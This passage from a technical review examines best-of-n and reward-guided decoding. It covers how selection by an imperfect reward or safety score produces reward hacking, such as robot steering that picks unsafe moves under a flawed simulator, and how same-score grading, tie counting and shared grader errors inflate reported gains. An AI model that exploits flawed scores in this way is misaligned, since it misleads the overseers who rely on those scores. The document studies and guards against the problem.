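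Wachi and colleagues apply the pessimistic selection rule to the responses that pass the filter, so the unsafe share can no longer approach 100% merely because n grows. The guarantee is loose, however. If 9.1% of the passing responses are unsafe and the average squared probability ratio is 2, it allows an unsafe share of up to 38%. In the experiment with the Beaver model, the rule kept the unsafe rate closer to that of random choice. With Skywork, the unsafe rate was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection, because the rule also weakened a ranking that favoured safe responses. The rule cannot remove unsafe responses that have already passed the filter.

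Similar errors appear when best-of-n controls a robot. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose short sequences of arm movements in a simulated environment. A second simulation, with deliberate errors, scored each proposal for safety and progress on the task. When the errors were noise in the predicted positions of objects, a rule that accepted only movements predicted to be safe still chose unsafe ones in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and 161 with 75. Averaged over all 60 tasks and three types of error, choosing among 75 candidates by a weighted sum of the two scores still raised the share of tasks completed safely, from 43.8% without selection to 47.0%. Using a simulation without errors raised it to 49.8%.

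Khattar and colleagues also used Wang and colleagues' method to fit the weights for safety and progress. With 75 candidates, the fitted weights raised safe completion from 70% to 86% in one group of tasks involving simulated human hands, where the second simulation exaggerated the arm's movements. Across all the tasks not used for fitting, the same weights raised it only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the simulation instead understated the arm's movements, fitting made both safety and task completion worse.

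## How the choice of score changes the reported gain

Researchers who propose a selection method have to measure how much it improves the responses. The easiest measure to use is the score used to select them, since the program has already computed it. Best-of-n does very well by that score, whatever it measures, because it picks the response that scores highest.

### Grading with the selecting score

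Suppose a program computes an arbitrary number from the text of each response, such as a checksum, and returns the candidate with the highest one. To grade the result, someone draws a fresh response from the reference model and checks which of the two has the higher checksum. The n candidates and the fresh response are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest checksum of all. The fresh response wins only if it is that one, which has probability 1/(n+1). Barring ties, the selected response therefore wins with probability

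1 − 1/(n+1) = n/(n+1).

The measured win rate is 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64. A checksum is unrelated to quality, so the true win rate is 50%.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) proves a more general result for methods that, like best-of-n, select a response by its percentile among the model's own responses. If no two responses tie, neither the same-score win rate nor the KL divergence depends on the reward or the reference model. For best-of-n, both depend only on n. One can therefore plot this win rate against KL divergence without running a language model, and the curve contains no information about how good the score is.

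Average reward has a similar weakness. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations, no matter how poorly the score tracks quality. The table shows gains in standard deviations for n = 16 under the joint normal model from the section on imperfect scores.

| Correlation of score with true quality | Same-score win rate | True win rate | Same-score gain | True gain |
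|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 50% | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 60% | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 74% | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 87% | 1.77 | 1.41 |

How ties are counted can change a win rate just as much. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are right, and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Best-of-16 almost always returns a right answer, which ties with a new response from the reference model half the time. Its win rate is about 50% if ties count as losses, 75% if they count as half a win, and 100% if they count as wins. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so two equally good methods each get 50%.

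### What human ratings showed in translation

In a machine translation study, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used automatic metrics in turn to select among 128 candidate translations. They graded each selection with all the metrics and compared the grades with human ratings. Neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations selected with the same metric and also of those selected with a different neural metric, so grading with another neural metric did not solve the problem.

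Neural translation metrics often start from similar pretrained models and are trained on the same public human ratings, so they tend to overrate the same translations. In the joint normal model, the best-of-16 gain measured by a second grader is 1.77 times that grader's correlation with the selecting score. If the selecting score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and 0.7 with the grader, the measured gain is 1.24 standard deviations, while the true gain is 0.88.

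A grader whose errors are unrelated to the selecting score's errors understates the gain. If both have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, their correlation with each other is only 0.25, and the gain measured by the grader is 0.44. A grader therefore overstates the gain when its correlation with the selecting score is higher than that score's correlation with true quality.

Kovacs and colleagues reduced the bias by selecting translations with an ensemble of metrics, and human raters scored these translations higher than those selected with a single metric. Only one person rated each translation, so the ratings are better evidence about averages than about individual translations.

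An overstated gain may still be partly real. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, professional translators rated translations selected with BLEURT, a trained metric, significantly higher than beam search output. The selected translations were also less likely under the translation model, so using that likelihood to measure quality would have been misleading.

### How alignment papers grade their methods

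Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, evaluated one method with several graders. The method transforms a reward so that it rises steeply around a prompt-specific threshold and levels off at a fixed maximum. The main results give the average reward from the same reward model used to steer decoding. Adding the transformation to ARGS, the token-by-token method described earlier, raised this average by 0.10 to 0.32 in all four test settings.

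Another of their experiments shows why that evidence is weak. As they increased the strength of ordinary ARGS, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 eventually preferred the unsteered response in more than 60% of comparisons. Capping the reward for each token lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's judgments of the steered responses.

Wang and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 compare their method with the unmodified versions of ARGS and controlled decoding. It rated their responses at least as good in 59% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the setting, with an average of 67%. They conclude that reward hacking does not explain the improvement. However, these figures count ties as wins, and the published results do not separate the two. Two equally good methods would also reach 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly.

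Three further tests used one reward model for steering and another for grading. The transformed reward scored higher than the unmodified one in all three, by 0.06 to 0.31. This is better evidence that the transformation helps, but the tests did not include unsteered responses, so they do not show whether steering itself raised the grading model's scores.

The response that best-of-n selects often depends on which reward model scores the candidates. When two reward models ranked the same ten responses to each of 300 prompts, they agreed on the best one for only 19.7% of prompts. Another pair agreed for 35.7%. Choosing at random would give 10% agreement.

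Li and colleagues, who developed CARDS, used four models to grade responses from a Mistral model. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Grader | Plain sampling | Best-of-20 | ARGS | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, which selected the text | 5.05 | 7.61 | 8.85 | 12.49 |
| Llama reward model | 6.05 | – | 2.05 | 6.14 |
| GPT-4 | 7.05 | 7.45 | 7.57 | 7.65 |
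| Claude 3 | 7.89 | 7.79 | 7.92 | 8.05 |

The selecting model gives CARDS more than twice the score it gives plain sampling, while the Llama reward model scores the two nearly equally. The selecting model scores ARGS above plain sampling, but the Llama reward model scores it below. GPT-4 and Claude 3 rated ARGS slightly above plain sampling, so the Llama reward model's low score may partly reflect errors in that model. Claude 3 rated best-of-20 slightly below plain sampling, although GPT-4 rated it higher.

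The reverse test used a Llama language model, with the Llama reward model selecting and the Mistral one grading. On the Llama reward model, CARDS came first with 8.30, against 7.56 for RAIN, a method in which the language model evaluates its own text. Some of the gain carried over to the Mistral reward model, where CARDS raised the score from 1.58 to 3.89, but RAIN scored 4.50. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the reward models having slightly different preferences, but the differences were large enough to change which method came first.

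Balashankar and colleagues trained a larger grader, which agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs. If a grader is right 77% of the time whichever method wrote the better response, a true win rate of 70% appears as 0.77 × 0.70 + 0.23 × 0.30, or 61%. Random errors like these make a gain look smaller. But the team's grader and selecting model came from the same model family and were trained on the same preference datasets, so shared errors could have inflated the result. The separate graders for alignment-aware decoding also shared training data with the tuned models on four datasets.

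A general language model used as a judge is less likely to share a reward model's errors, but it has its own biases. In both the CARDS and reward-shaping papers, the GPT-4 prompt lists level of detail as a criterion, which may favour longer answers. In the LARA experiments, changing the safety weight hardly affected GPT-4o-mini's scores but clearly affected those from separate reward and cost models.

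| Grader | Example | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selecting model | Wang and colleagues, main results | Whether the method raises its own score | Whether quality improved |
| A second reward model | Li and colleagues, cross-evaluation | Errors specific to the first model | Errors that both models share |
| A separately trained, larger model | Balashankar and colleagues | Errors due to the selecting model's small size | Errors from shared training data |
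| A general language model | GPT-4 in the CARDS and reward-shaping papers | Incoherent or unhelpful text with a high reward | Its own bias towards length or detail |
| People | Kovacs and colleagues | Whether raters prefer the result | Errors that raters do not notice |
| Checkable answers | GSM8K | Whether the final answer is right | Faulty reasoning, tone and most kinds of harm |

### Baselines, computation and length

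The baseline affects the size of a gain as much as the grader does. The formula n/(n+1) applies only to comparisons with a fresh sample. If the baseline is instead the greedy response, and it scores higher than a fraction u of samples, best-of-n beats it on that score with probability 1 − uⁿ. For n = 16, this is 97% if the greedy response is at the 80th percentile and 56% if it is at the 95th. Greedy responses tend to have high likelihoods, so this matters most when likelihood is the score. A sampled baseline also has to use the same temperature as the candidates. In one of the earlier likelihood experiments, lowering the temperature accounted for about six sevenths of the gain over an ordinary sample.

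Methods that use the same number of candidates can require very different amounts of computation, and a fair comparison also depends on whether computation is measured in model calls or time. In the CARDS experiments with Llama, ARGS should be compared with about best-of-40 when matched on model calls, but best-of-20 when matched on time. CARDS should be compared with best-of-6 or best-of-7 on either measure.

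Those times can change when a server handles many requests together. Best-of-n candidates are easy to generate in parallel, but CARDS has to decide where each segment ends. When Li and colleagues processed four prompts at once and ended their segments at the same points, the selecting model's average score for Mistral fell from 12.17 to 9.74, while the average score from GPT-4 fell only from 7.66 to 7.48.

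Plots of reward against KL divergence can also mix different kinds of measurement, because papers often use the upper bound described earlier for best-of-n but estimate the divergence of trained models from samples. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator for best-of-n that also uses the reference model's probability for the returned response. In the earlier example with two equally likely outputs, this estimator gives almost exactly the true divergence at n = 16. If no response has a probability above δ, the original bound exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 for n = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

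Longer responses can score higher with both the selector and the grader. Li and colleagues found that their reward model gave longer responses higher scores on average. In a length-controlled comparison with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval requests, CARDS raised Mistral's win rate from 5.9% to 6.8%, a modest gain compared with the jump in the selector's score. Papers can help readers judge the effect of length by reporting each method's average response length and results for responses of similar length.

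A result at one value of n may also reverse at another. In the earlier example with two imperfect scorers, the one that did better at 16 candidates did much worse at 64. Averages can also omit failures. Wang and colleagues left controlled decoding with Llama out of their main results because the unmodified method had not improved on the unsteered model in either test. They explain the omission and describe the failed attempts, but their average win rate covers only settings where steering already worked.

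### A protocol for comparing scores

A fair comparison of scores changes only the score used to select from a fixed set of candidates. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* made such a comparison possible for translation by publishing its candidate lists and human ratings. Researchers could make the same kind of comparison for best-of-n on other tasks.

1. Draw one pool of candidates per prompt, for example 256 each for several hundred prompts, and save their lengths and log-probabilities. Draw a separate pool for each temperature.
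2. Score every candidate with every scoring function, including a checksum as a control. Under an independent grader, the checksum should have a win rate of about 50%. A clearly different result points to a fault in the procedure.
3. Calculate results for many values of n from the same pool. If candidates are ranked from lowest to highest score, the one at rank i in a pool of N is the best of a random n with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
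4. Add a random selector and an oracle, which always picks the candidate with the highest true reward. Report the share of the possible gain that each score achieves: (selected − random)/(oracle − random).
5. Grade with checkable answers where they exist. Otherwise use people who do not know which method selected a response, or a judge whose agreement with people the researchers have measured on these candidates.
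6. Choose weights, temperatures and n on separate prompts, then report wins, ties and losses separately on the test prompts.

The formula in step 3 uses the whole pool, so its results are less noisy than those from drawing a single set of n candidates. With the four ibuprofen answers and n = 2, selection by reward model returns D half of the time, C a third of the time and B a sixth of the time. It never returns A, which scores below every other candidate.

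The formula also reduces human grading. At n = 16, the 50 highest-scoring candidates in a pool of 256 account for about 97% of the selections, so raters can concentrate on those and a random sample of the rest. The pool should be several times larger than the largest n, because a pool of exactly n candidates provides only one selection per prompt.

Noisy ratings can make the oracle's response look better than it is. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good and human ratings differ only by chance. The candidate with the highest rating will appear, on average, 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean, because the same ratings are used to choose it and to grade it. The oracle's response should therefore be chosen with one set of ratings and graded with a second, independent set.

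Controlled decoding generates responses that are not in the pool, so the protocol needs one more comparison. Researchers can have the same independent grader compare these responses with those from best-of-n, using the value of n that requires the same compute on the same hardware. They can also use the controlled-decoding score to select complete responses from the pool, to find out whether a difference comes from the score or the search.
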